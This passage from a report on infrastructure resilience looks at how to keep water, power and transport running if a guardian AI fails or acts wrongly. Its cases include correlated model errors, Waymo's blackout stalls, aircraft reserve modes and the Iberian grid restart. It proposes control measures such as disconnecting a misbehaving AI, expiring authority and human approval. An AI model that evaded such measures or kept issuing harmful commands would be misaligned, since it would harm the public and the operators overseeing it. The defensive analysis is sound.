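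*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. On its 62 tasks, the weaker models' error patterns had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found, but it concerns a single pair of models and a different measure of error. Kim and colleagues' larger study deserves more weight, though its models date from 2025 or earlier, and the pattern it found may not continue up to superintelligence.

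Deliberate variety somewhat reduces shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), AI models wrote exact mathematical statements of what a program should do. When the models wrote two versions in the same formal language, pairs of wrong versions had the same meaning 25.2% of the time. Using two different languages lowered that to 21.9%, and on a second test it lowered the figure from 10.1% to 5.7%.

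Even if better models share more of their mistakes, two of them may fail together less often, because they make fewer mistakes in total. To use invented inputs, if each model's failure rate (p) fell from 1% to 0.1% while the shared fraction of failures (β) rose from 40% to 60%, the chance of a joint failure would fall from about 0.4% to 0.06%. The second model would be less useful as a backup, though, because it would catch four in ten of the first one's failures instead of six in ten.

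### Copies of the guardian

Copies in separate places, with separate power supplies, are a sensible precaution against the guardian being stopped by a fire, flood or broken machine. They would do almost nothing about a flaw in the AI itself, so they should not be counted as protection against it acting wrongly. For such a flaw β is close to 1, and a vote among identical copies would produce a unanimous wrong answer. An attacker who found a way into one copy could probably get into the rest the same way.

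### Several guardians from different makers

Guardians from different makers would probably share fewer flaws than copies. Nobody knows how many fewer, and it would be very hard to find out. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability that lives depend on. Under a standard statistical rule, if n trials pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that two guardians fail together less than once in 10,000 years, someone would have to watch them for about 30,000 years without seeing a joint failure. Simulations could speed this up, but they would cover only the threats their designers had imagined.

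The risk from having several guardians also depends on whether each can act alone. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in a given year, with β at 10%. If either of two guardians can act alone, the chance that at least one does something harmful is 0.19%, nearly twice the risk from a single guardian. If both must agree, the chance of a harmful action falls to 0.01%, but there is a 0.19% chance that protection lapses because at least one of them fails.

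Swedish railways faced a simpler version of this choice because stopping trains was safe. They used two separately written programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. An AI protector that stopped whenever its partner disagreed would leave people unprotected, and any pumps it controlled might stop too.

A majority vote among three guardians would reduce both risks to about 0.01%. It would also require three aligned superintelligent systems, none able to overpower the others.

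### A simple controller without AI

A controller that follows a few fixed rules could keep a pump running at a safe pressure, so the water supply would not fail along with the guardian. It could not replace the guardian's protection, because it could not foresee threats such as an engineered pandemic.

A simple controller's reliability is easier to establish. Avizienis himself thought that exhaustive checking or mathematical proof might suit obviously simple functions better than multiple versions. The controller would not need to be very reliable. In the beta-factor example, when the first AI has failed, a second also fails about 10% of the time. A simple controller that failed independently of the AI would be as good if it failed 10% of the time when needed, and ten times better if it failed 1% of the time.

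This advantage depends on keeping the controller and everything it relies on separate, as was done for Unit 6's generator but not for those at Units 2 and 4. The controller would need its own electricity, sensors and wiring to the pumps, and the guardian should not be able to reprogram it. If an AI wrote its software, people would have to check the code thoroughly, because AI-written programs often fail on the same inputs. The controller would also need a way to take over from a guardian that was still sending commands, but the wrong ones. Fixed limits on pressure and chemical doses could catch the crudest of these commands, but would miss harmful ones that stayed within the limits.

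Operators could measure much of this themselves. If they disconnected the AI thirty times and the controller took over every time, they could be 95% confident that the controller fails less than about one time in ten. The tests would have to cut power and communications as well as the AI, because a backup can work in one failure and not in a wider one. Fukushima's generators started when the earthquake cut the power lines, and they ran well until the tsunami flooded the plant.

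## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout and aircraft that must keep flying

Some backups cope with small failures but not large ones. Waymo's driverless taxis rely on advice from remote staff when their software has low confidence in its next move. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark across the city. So many cars needed help at once that the remote staff fell behind, and robotaxis stood in the road waiting for replies.

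### How a precaution blocked the streets

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends advice rather than steering the car, and the car then normally drives on by itself.

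In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

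Waymo's software could usually handle a junction where the traffic lights were out. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

In ordinary traffic, cars need help at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide. In the blackout, the cars needed help at the same time and for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. The stopped cars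 can also hold up others, which may then need help too.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. Some had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company told KQED that staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars in 62 cases. The figure of 1,500 stalled cars in some accounts is a count of stops, about two for each car in the area.

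At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo blocked its way, and a public transport vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo so that more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, spent over two and a half hours on Waymo's hotline, including 53 minutes on one call. The agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks its records miss many more, but acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

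### A safe stop for one car can be harmful for a fleet

Stopping when unsure is a fail-safe design, in which a machine stops in a harmless state when something breaks. For example, air pressure holds a lorry's parking brakes off, so a serious leak makes them clamp on. A fail-operational design keeps the essential function running when something breaks, as a hospital does when its generator takes over from the grid.

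Whether stopping is harmless depends on what is around the vehicle. Other drivers can steer around one taxi stopped at a junction, but several may block the junction. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have needed to free certain cars before others. That is difficult if the operator's system treats each car independently.

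A "minimal risk condition" is the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

A fault inside a company's own system can also stop a fleet. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some stalled on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, and that China suspended new permits for driverless cars a few weeks later. Police knew of no injuries, but *Baidu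 robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped ones.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem in San Francisco was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The timing partly supports him, since the ambulance set out at 5:14 pm, 41 minutes before the suspension. But the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, so suspending service earlier would have helped only if Waymo could also have cleared the cars from the streets.

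Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, considered the blackout foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. This seems sensible, because testing cars one at a time cannot show what happens when hundreds need help at once.

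Koopman also worried about earthquakes. Some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections, although Waymo blamed the backlog in its filing. An earthquake could well cut those connections, and then remote staff could not help, however many there were.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information so they ask for confirmation less often. Its representatives told the city hearing that they had improved training for hotline staff and begun ranking problems by urgency, but they would not say how many people they had added to handle surges.

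New state rules followed in April. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when emergency officials close an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised cars, and let the department limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

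San Francisco had asked for more, wanting each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test it in exercises with the city. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a member of the Public Utilities Commission proposed in September, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, but not emergency planning. A month earlier, the commission had approved Waymo's expansion across much of the state, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026).

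Waymo's cars have kept getting stuck in groups despite the changes made since the blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of them, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Unlike a paused car, a car with a flat battery cannot drive off when the road clears. Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In November, during a storm described in Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo may have solved the problem of dark signals but not the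 general problem of many cars meeting the same difficulty at once.

### Why aircraft have reserve modes

An airliner cannot stop in the air. From cruising altitude it can glide for perhaps 20 minutes without engines, but without working controls it may have much less time. In many modern airliners, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Those computers have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault.

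The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes. In each computer, one processor issues commands while the other two monitor it. The aircraft uses the middle of the three computers' results, so a single wildly wrong result has no effect. All nine processors run the same program, although different compilers translated it for each make. A mistake in the program could therefore affect all nine.

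For that reason the 777 also has a direct mode, which pilots can select with a switch. In this mode, simpler electronic units send the pilots' commands to the control surfaces without using the flight computers. If the aircraft loses all electrical power, cables still move a few surfaces, which should be enough to fly straight and level while the crew try to restore power.

Airbus's reserve modes remove functions in stages, and each mode needs less equipment and information than the one before. On an A320, the computers normally prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply. After certain failures of sensors or computers, control drops to "alternate law", which keeps some automatic help but loses much of this protection. Further failures lead to "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick. If all the flight computers stop, the pilots can use the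 rudder and a hand-operated trim wheel to keep the aircraft under basic control until they restart some of the computers.

During launch and landing, the Space Shuttle used four computers running identical software, which could outvote a broken one but not correct a flaw they all shared. A fifth ran a smaller program from a different company, with only the functions needed to reach orbit or return safely. An astronaut had to press a button to put it in control, which no crew ever did in flight. Experiments have cast doubt on how far separately written programs fail independently of each other. The fifth computer also introduced a problem in April 1981, when a timing error prevented it from synchronising with the others and NASA postponed the Shuttle's first launch by two days. The Shuttle could wait safely because it was still on the ground.

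A reserve mode also depends on the people who have to use it. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, as the designers intended. The aircraft could still fly, but the startled crew put it into a stall and did not recover from it. All 228 people on board died.

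### Which essential services can stop safely

Some essential services can stop for days, but others, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop at all. The times below are rough, and individual sites vary widely.

| Service | Is there a safe stopped state? | How long does it stay safe? | What reduced service would suffice for a while? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | For the equipment, yes: automatic switches disconnect it before it burns out. For many customers, no | Hours: the substation batteries that operators need for a restart often last about eight | Power for hospitals, waterworks and phone masts, and a few hours a day for homes |
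| Water treatment | Yes, while storage tanks keep the pipes under pressure | Often about a day, but less during a large fire | Low pressure and hand-dosed chlorine, with advice to boil water |
| Hospital ventilators | No | Minutes at most, though a built-in battery can delay the stop by half an hour or more | A hand-squeezed bag, or a basic ventilator on fixed settings |
| Nuclear cooling | No: as at Fukushima, the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown | Hours in many older plants, and about three days in some newer designs that need no power for cooling | A small fraction of normal cooling, since after a day the heat is about 0.5% of full output |
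| Food logistics | Yes for dry goods, no for livestock and chilled food | Days for dry goods, and about four hours for food in a closed refrigerator without power | Fixed deliveries of a few staples, ordered by telephone or on paper |
| Telecoms | For the equipment, yes. For emergency callers, no | No time at all for emergency calls, though batteries can keep many masts running for a few hours | Emergency calls and text messages, without video |

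Shutting down the grid is useful, even though customers suffer, because it can protect equipment. Large transformers can take months or years to replace, so a blackout that leaves them intact is far easier to end than one that destroys them. A grid needs both fail-safe equipment and some way to keep supplying its most important customers.

Most of the reduced services in the table are much simpler than the full ones. Fixed settings or a person with a telephone could provide several of them without AI. Food is the most likely exception, because sharing scarce supplies among millions of people without good information would be slow and wasteful.

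A reduced service that works for one patient or one site may not work for all of them at once, just as Waymo's remote staff could help a few cars but not hundreds. A nurse can squeeze a bag for one patient whose ventilator breaks. If 20 ventilators stopped, the hospital would need 20 people squeezing bags at all times, or 60 a day in eight-hour shifts. Ordering food by telephone would also fail if the telephones were down. Planners need to check that the reduced services could all run during the same emergency with the staff, fuel and batteries available.

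### Systems that keep going when they are wrong

A system built to keep going may keep going when it is wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors. If they disagree, it switches MCAS off, and the aircraft can keep flying without it.

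Waymo has to balance the same two errors. Its cautious approach may help explain why, by its own count, its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. The changes after the blackout let cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer human checks, which should prevent jams but gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

On freeways, Waymo's cars have kept going when they should have stopped. In November 2026 the DMV banned them from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three entered one closed stretch of Highway 101, without a collision or injury. Nothing suggests that the changes made after the blackout caused these incidents. Waymo then took its cars off freeways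 in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Withdrawing the whole fleet from freeways did little harm because passengers could take other roads or other cars.

When a system may be wrong, continuing is the better choice if

chance of being wrong × harm from the wrong action < harm from stopping.

Suppose that an AI running a waterworks receives conflicting sensor readings, and there is a 10% chance that it is about to put a dangerous amount of chemicals into the water. If doing so would cause 100 units of harm, continuing causes 10 units on average. Stopping might cause only one unit if the storage tanks are full, so the plant should stop, but 50 if they are empty, so it should continue. (These figures are invented.) Stored water therefore gives operators extra time for repairs and also lets them set the controls to stop at the first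 sign of trouble, when they might otherwise have to accept the risk of continuing.

The operators could often do better than either choice by stopping the AI and running the pumps on fixed settings, much as an Airbus drops to direct law. If a guardian AI ran the waterworks, the water supply could be fail-operational while the guardian's authority over it was fail-safe. The operators could set fixed limits on the guardian, let staff override it, and make its authority expire unless people regularly renewed it. But the Amazon outage suggests that thousands of sites trying to renew at once could create a backlog.

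The guardian's protective work is harder to make fail-safe. Stopping the guardian would expose people to the threats it was holding back, but letting it continue could be disastrous if it was wrong. In a reduced mode, it might keep watching for threats and warning people, but need their approval to act. Its warnings might be too late or wrong, but people would still have some protection while they investigated the failure.

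## The Iberian blackout of 2025: restarting a power grid from nothing

A power grid can protect its equipment by shutting down, but people then have to restart it. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and 55 million people lost power. Engineers restored Portugal's high-voltage transmission network after 12 hours and Spain's after nearly 16. AI played no known part in the blackout, but the recovery is a rare example of people restarting the grids of whole countries. It therefore helps test the premise that nobody could restore essential services in time after a joint failure.

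### Ninety seconds

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to result from too much voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to several factors that together let the voltage in Spain run out of control.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the physics for non-specialists. A long power line lowers the voltage when it carries a lot of current and raises it when it carries little. Operators can counter a rise with power stations or with reactors, which are large coils unrelated to nuclear power. Both absorb reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work.

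Half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed two bouts of this with standard measures, which included reconnecting ten lines and cutting exports to France. Those measures left many lines carrying less current, so the voltage rose. It was still within Spain's limits when plants began to disconnect:

- At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada shut off because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts (MW) of generation with it.
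- At 12:33:16 the grid lost another 727 MW in Badajoz, and a second later 928 MW across five provinces.
- By 12:33:18 the system was beyond saving, according to the panel's leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).
- At 12:33:21 protective devices cut the main lines to France, which kept the failure from spreading through Europe. Three seconds later the collapse was complete.

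Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. Without it the voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected.

The grid was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, with only 21 seconds between the first large loss and the point of no return. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was switched off at the time, and staff could not connect it by hand quickly enough. Bialek notes that about half of France's reactors can connect automatically. The grid's last defence, which automatically disconnects customers when generation falls short, took still more load off the lines and pushed the voltage higher. Investigators found that blocking it would not have saved the grid.

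The blackout was also partly a common-cause failure. Operators run the Spanish grid to survive the loss of any one component, but this gives little protection when one condition can disconnect many plants. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, points out that at least nine plants disconnected wrongly, while the transmission voltage was still within limits.

Better design, using methods engineers already know, could probably have prevented the collapse. Red Eléctrica cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not occur if conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power. The company has an interest in this finding, because Spain's regulator began investigating both it and the big generating companies in April 2026. But Bialek, who has no such interest, also thinks Spain neglected voltage control. Its wind and solar plants could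 have helped regulate voltage, as Portugal's do, but Spanish rules did not require them to.

### How a black start works

A black start restarts a dead grid from generators that need no outside electricity. Most large power stations cannot start this way, because they need power for pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. The process has five steps:

1. **One plant starts alone.** Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this. A battery or a small diesel generator can supply enough electricity to open the water gates and magnetise the generator.
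2. **Operators connect a line to a larger plant**, which uses the electricity to start its own equipment. An empty line pushes the voltage up, so the effect that helped bring down the Spanish grid also makes it harder to restart.
3. **They add customers in small blocks.** Each block slows the generators slightly until the plant produces more power. In Portugal the first blocks were about 5 MW, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*.
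4. **They hold frequency and voltage steady** after each block. In Europe the current alternates 50 times a second. If the frequency or voltage strays too far, protective devices disconnect the plant and operators must begin again.
5. **They join the islands**, the separate parts of the grid that they have restarted. Before closing the switch between two islands, they must match the voltage, the frequency and the timing of the alternating current on both sides.

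A 5 MW block is 5% of the load on an island supplying 100 MW, but only 0.02% of the load on a grid the size of Spain's. A restart therefore begins slowly and speeds up. Portugal had to restore 5,900 MW. Growing a 100 MW island to that size in 5 MW blocks would take 1,160 steps. If operators could add 5% of the island's current load each time, it would take only 84. Real restarts are less regular, but the calculation shows why joining islands helps and why a mistake in the first hours is serious.

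Operators can skip the first step if a neighbouring grid is still live. They can take power across the border and extend the live network outwards, while the neighbour's whole grid keeps the frequency steady.

### How Spain and Portugal restarted

Spain began with help from its neighbours and added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts and later got help from Spain. Times below are in Spanish time, an hour ahead of Portugal's, and come mainly from ENTSO-E's (2025) chronology, published soon after the blackout. PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout* adds the times of Portugal's requests to its power stations, and Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the number of electrical islands in Spain.

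| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal asks its two black-start plants to start |
| 12:44 | The first line from France into Spain is live again |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco to Spain is live again |
| 13:35 | A second French link, at the eastern end of the border, is live |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two plants start successfully, each forming an island |
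| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live |
| 21:35 | A higher-voltage line joins the two countries in the south |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Spain had outside power 11 minutes after the collapse. Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power, and the first of Portugal's two restart plants started about three and a half hours after the request. The Portuguese grid operator, REN, then supplied the areas around the two plants. It planned to reconnect hospitals, security forces, airports and other transport first, according to REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025).

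Homes can still be without power after the transmission grid is restored, because local networks have to reconnect their customers. REN's *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025) reports that 85 of the company's 89 substations and switching stations were live by 23:00 Spanish time, but only about 2.5 million of Portugal's more than six million consumers were connected. In Spain, 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

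Kaschnitz considered the recovery quite rapid, but heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* attributes at least seven deaths indirectly to the blackout, three of them from generator fumes.

### Failed starts and the case for testing

Some black-start plants in the two countries did not start on the first attempt. ENTSO-E's chronology mentions failed attempts in Portugal before 16:11 but gives no reason for them. Some lines also disconnected repeatedly as operators tried to restore them, and Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports that operators had to rebuild some islands.

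The panel recommends black-start tests preferably every three years, or after a major event, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Where possible, the tests should account for how the generators and customers on the planned island would behave. Digital Substation, a trade publication, describes the second trigger as a significant change to a plant's voltage regulator or protection systems. Settings that suit a plant on a large, steady grid may be wrong for a small island, where connecting each new block of customers disturbs the frequency, so a plant could pass a test of starting alone and still fail once it had customers to supply.

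A test every three years would find many faults, but even after ten straight successes over about 30 years, operators could be 95% confident only that the plant fails less than about one time in four. They could learn faster by combining results from similar plants and by testing the start-up equipment more often. The later steps are harder to test because a realistic trial puts customers at risk of losing power, so operators also need simulations for those steps.

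More plants would help as well. Portugal's prime minister said the day after the blackout that the country's two black-start plants were not enough. ECO News' *Government targets two power plants for black start function* reports that the government wanted to add two more, at Baixo Sabor and Alqueva. But if the first attempts failed because of a setting that all the plants shared, the new plants might fail in the same way.

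### What a restart needs besides generators

A restart needs people who know how to do it, and most of them will have to learn through exercises. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites an estimate of one or two major outages a year worldwide. They are so rare in any one country that an operator may spend a whole career without seeing one. Staff also need an agreed plan that sets out which plants start first, which lines they energise and which customers are reconnected next. If the plan exists only on a computer, staff may not be able to read it during a blackout.

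Control room operators must be able to talk to power stations, local networks and large customers. If a local network reconnects 20 MW when the operators expected 5 MW, the island may collapse. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports communication problems between several local network operators and large users in Spain and Portugal. Mobile phones may also stop working partway through a restart, when the masts' batteries run out.

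Substations, where operators switch lines and change the voltage, need batteries too. These power the switches, the protective devices and the links that let a distant control room operate them. Once a substation's battery is flat, somebody has to go there and either connect a portable generator or, where the equipment allows it, operate the switches by hand.

Kaschnitz recommended guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, about eight hours longer than the Spanish restart took. Spain has also drafted a decree on the resilience of telecommunications networks, which the country's regulator, the CNMC, discusses in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente*.

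### When the batteries run out first

Suppose that a country has 100 substations, each with a battery that lasts eight hours, and that operators can restore them at a steady rate over 12 hours. The substations that get power back in the first eight hours can recharge. The rest go dead while they wait. The share that goes dead is

1 − (battery life ÷ restoration time) = 1 − 8/12 = one third,

or about 33 substations.

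Five crews with portable generators can revive the substations, and each visit takes two hours. If the crews set out only when the batteries fail, they need seven rounds of visits, or 14 hours, so the last substation comes back 22 hours after the blackout. A four-hour shortfall in battery life therefore delays the end of the restart by ten hours.

If the same crews leave as soon as the blackout begins and visit the substations that would otherwise go dead, the restart takes about 14 hours. Somebody would have to recognise at once that the outage will be long and know which substations will be the last to regain power. Batteries that last 12 hours would make the visits unnecessary. Where those cost too much, operators could make the existing batteries last longer by switching off equipment that the restart doesn't need.

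The example leaves out the telephones. If the phone masts also run out of battery power after eight hours, the control room may lose touch with the crews. Restoration then slows, so more batteries run out, which slows it further. The first eight hours therefore matter more than the rest, and an early failure, such as a black-start plant that needs several attempts, can have large effects later.

### If an AI ran the grid and is gone

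The blackout strengthens the argument for automatic control, because people could not have reacted in 21 seconds. But the panel's proposed remedies do not need a general-purpose AI. Wind and solar plants can adjust to the local voltage, and reactors can switch on when it passes a set level. This local control would keep working if a guardian failed. A restart takes hours, so people have time to make the main decisions themselves, provided they know how.

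If an AI normally ran the grid, restarting without it could be harder because operators might be out of practice or lack information that only the AI had been using. Digital Substation notes that Spain's local network operators could not see the output of solar installations smaller than 1 MW in real time. An AI might estimate that output well from weather data. Without such estimates, operators would not know how much power a neighbourhood would draw when they reconnected it, or how much its rooftop panels would feed back some minutes later. They would have to reconnect customers in smaller blocks and wait longer between them.

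If this doubled the restoration time in the battery example from 12 hours to 24, two thirds of the substations would go dead instead of one third. If five crews waited for the batteries to fail, the restart would take 36 hours. Losing the AI would make the restart 14 hours longer than in the original example, even with the same generators, lines and crews.

Operators could not count on having the AI's help early in the restart. Data centres and the grid would depend on each other, and a large AI data centre can draw 100 MW or more. If each new block of load is limited to 5% of what an island already supplies, operators could not connect 100 MW at once until the island was supplying 2,000 MW, about a third of what Portugal lost. They could connect the data centre in stages, but each stage would take power from other customers. A guardian with its own generators would avoid this problem for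 as long as its fuel lasted.

If the AI had caused the blackout by acting wrongly, restoring power to its data centre, or to equipment that obeyed it, could let it send harmful commands again. Operators would need to cut its control links before energising anything, and they would need switches and protective devices that worked without it. A black-start test that left the AI connected would not show whether they could do this, so the tests the panel recommends would need a version in which staff disconnect the AI first and work from the written plan.

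### If no neighbouring grid is live

Portugal's experience gives some idea of a restart without a live neighbour, because it had no power from abroad for the first six hours. A connection to Spain then sped up the restart, which Portugal finished less than six hours after the first line went live. The comparison with Spain is imperfect, because Spain also had more black-start plants and a much larger grid to restore. Spain's eight islands suggest that it could have restarted without France and Morocco, but probably more slowly and with more substations running out of battery power.

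France could help Spain restart because the lines across the border disconnected in time, and because the fault lay in how Spain controlled voltage, which France did differently. If one guardian AI ran every grid in Europe, a fault in it could stop them all, and automatic disconnection at the borders would not help, because no neighbour would have power to share. Countries could protect themselves by keeping different control systems on each side of a border, as well as the switches that separate them. Each would still need enough black-start plants to restart alone.

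Without neighbouring grids, operators might also have to keep islands running separately for much longer than a day, as parts of Ukraine have had to do. An island with one main plant has little reserve, so it can black out if that plant fails.

### Great Britain's restoration standard

By law, Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must be able to restart the grid and restore 60% of peak demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for having everything in place. NESO publishes a yearly plan for checking its progress and submits it to the energy regulator, Ofgem, according to its *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024).

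The regional part of the target prevents NESO from meeting it while leaving a region without power. If the target were only national and the seven regions had equal demand, NESO could reach 60% by restoring 70% of demand in six regions and none in the seventh.

Spain and Portugal did well by this measure, since Spain restored nearly all its demand in less than 19 hours. But they had advantages that a British restart might lack. The collapse did not destroy large parts of the grid, as a war or an extreme solar storm might, and the neighbouring French grid was still running. Undersea direct-current cables link Great Britain to its neighbours, and the older types cannot send power into a dead grid. The British limit of five days allows for a harder case than the Iberian one.

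A capability target also needs evidence that it can be met. In Spain, some power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and the operator found this out during the collapse. Providers with black-start contracts could also fall short when needed, which is why the tests matter. A regulator worried about joint failure could require NESO to show that it can meet the target with its AI tools switched off and no power from abroad.

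The standard also implies that backup supplies must last much longer than batteries usually do. Some customers could wait up to 120 hours for power, and the substations and telephone links that serve them would still have to work at the end of that time. That is far longer than an eight-hour battery lasts, and five times the 24 hours that Kaschnitz recommended for telecommunications. Most of those sites would need generators, with fuel deliveries that did not depend on the grid.

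## Ukraine's power grid: manual control and local generation under attack

In 2015 a cyberattack left Ukrainian utilities without their automation, and crews restored electricity by hand. Since 2022 Russian missiles and drones have left the utilities without most of their power stations and wrecked so much of the national grid that towns have installed thousands of small generators. Neither case involved a failing AI, but both tested forms of decoupling, the first by running a grid without its usual controls and the second by running essential services without the grid.

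### Six hours by hand

On 23 December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors and switched off more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how they also tried to delay the recovery. They disabled the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls and set backup power supplies to switch off.

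The distributors took the automated controls offline and sent engineers to the substations, where they reconnected the lines by hand. Power was back within six hours. According to E&E News, the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. These worked because they needed no converter, network or control room, so the attackers could not reach them remotely. A substation that people could operate only over the network would have stayed without power until somebody replaced the converter.

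The automation took far longer to recover. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the substations' circuit breakers remotely. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they did not trust their networks. People who had cut off a guardian AI for acting wrongly would face the same problem. They might restore the water supply in a day but still need months to find out which controllers were safe to reconnect. A manual fallback therefore needs enough staff to run for months.

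Recovery was easier than it would be after a joint failure. The attackers did little damage to the grid itself, and most of the country kept its power. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national system as low. The weather was also unusually mild that day, so the outage put fewer people in danger.

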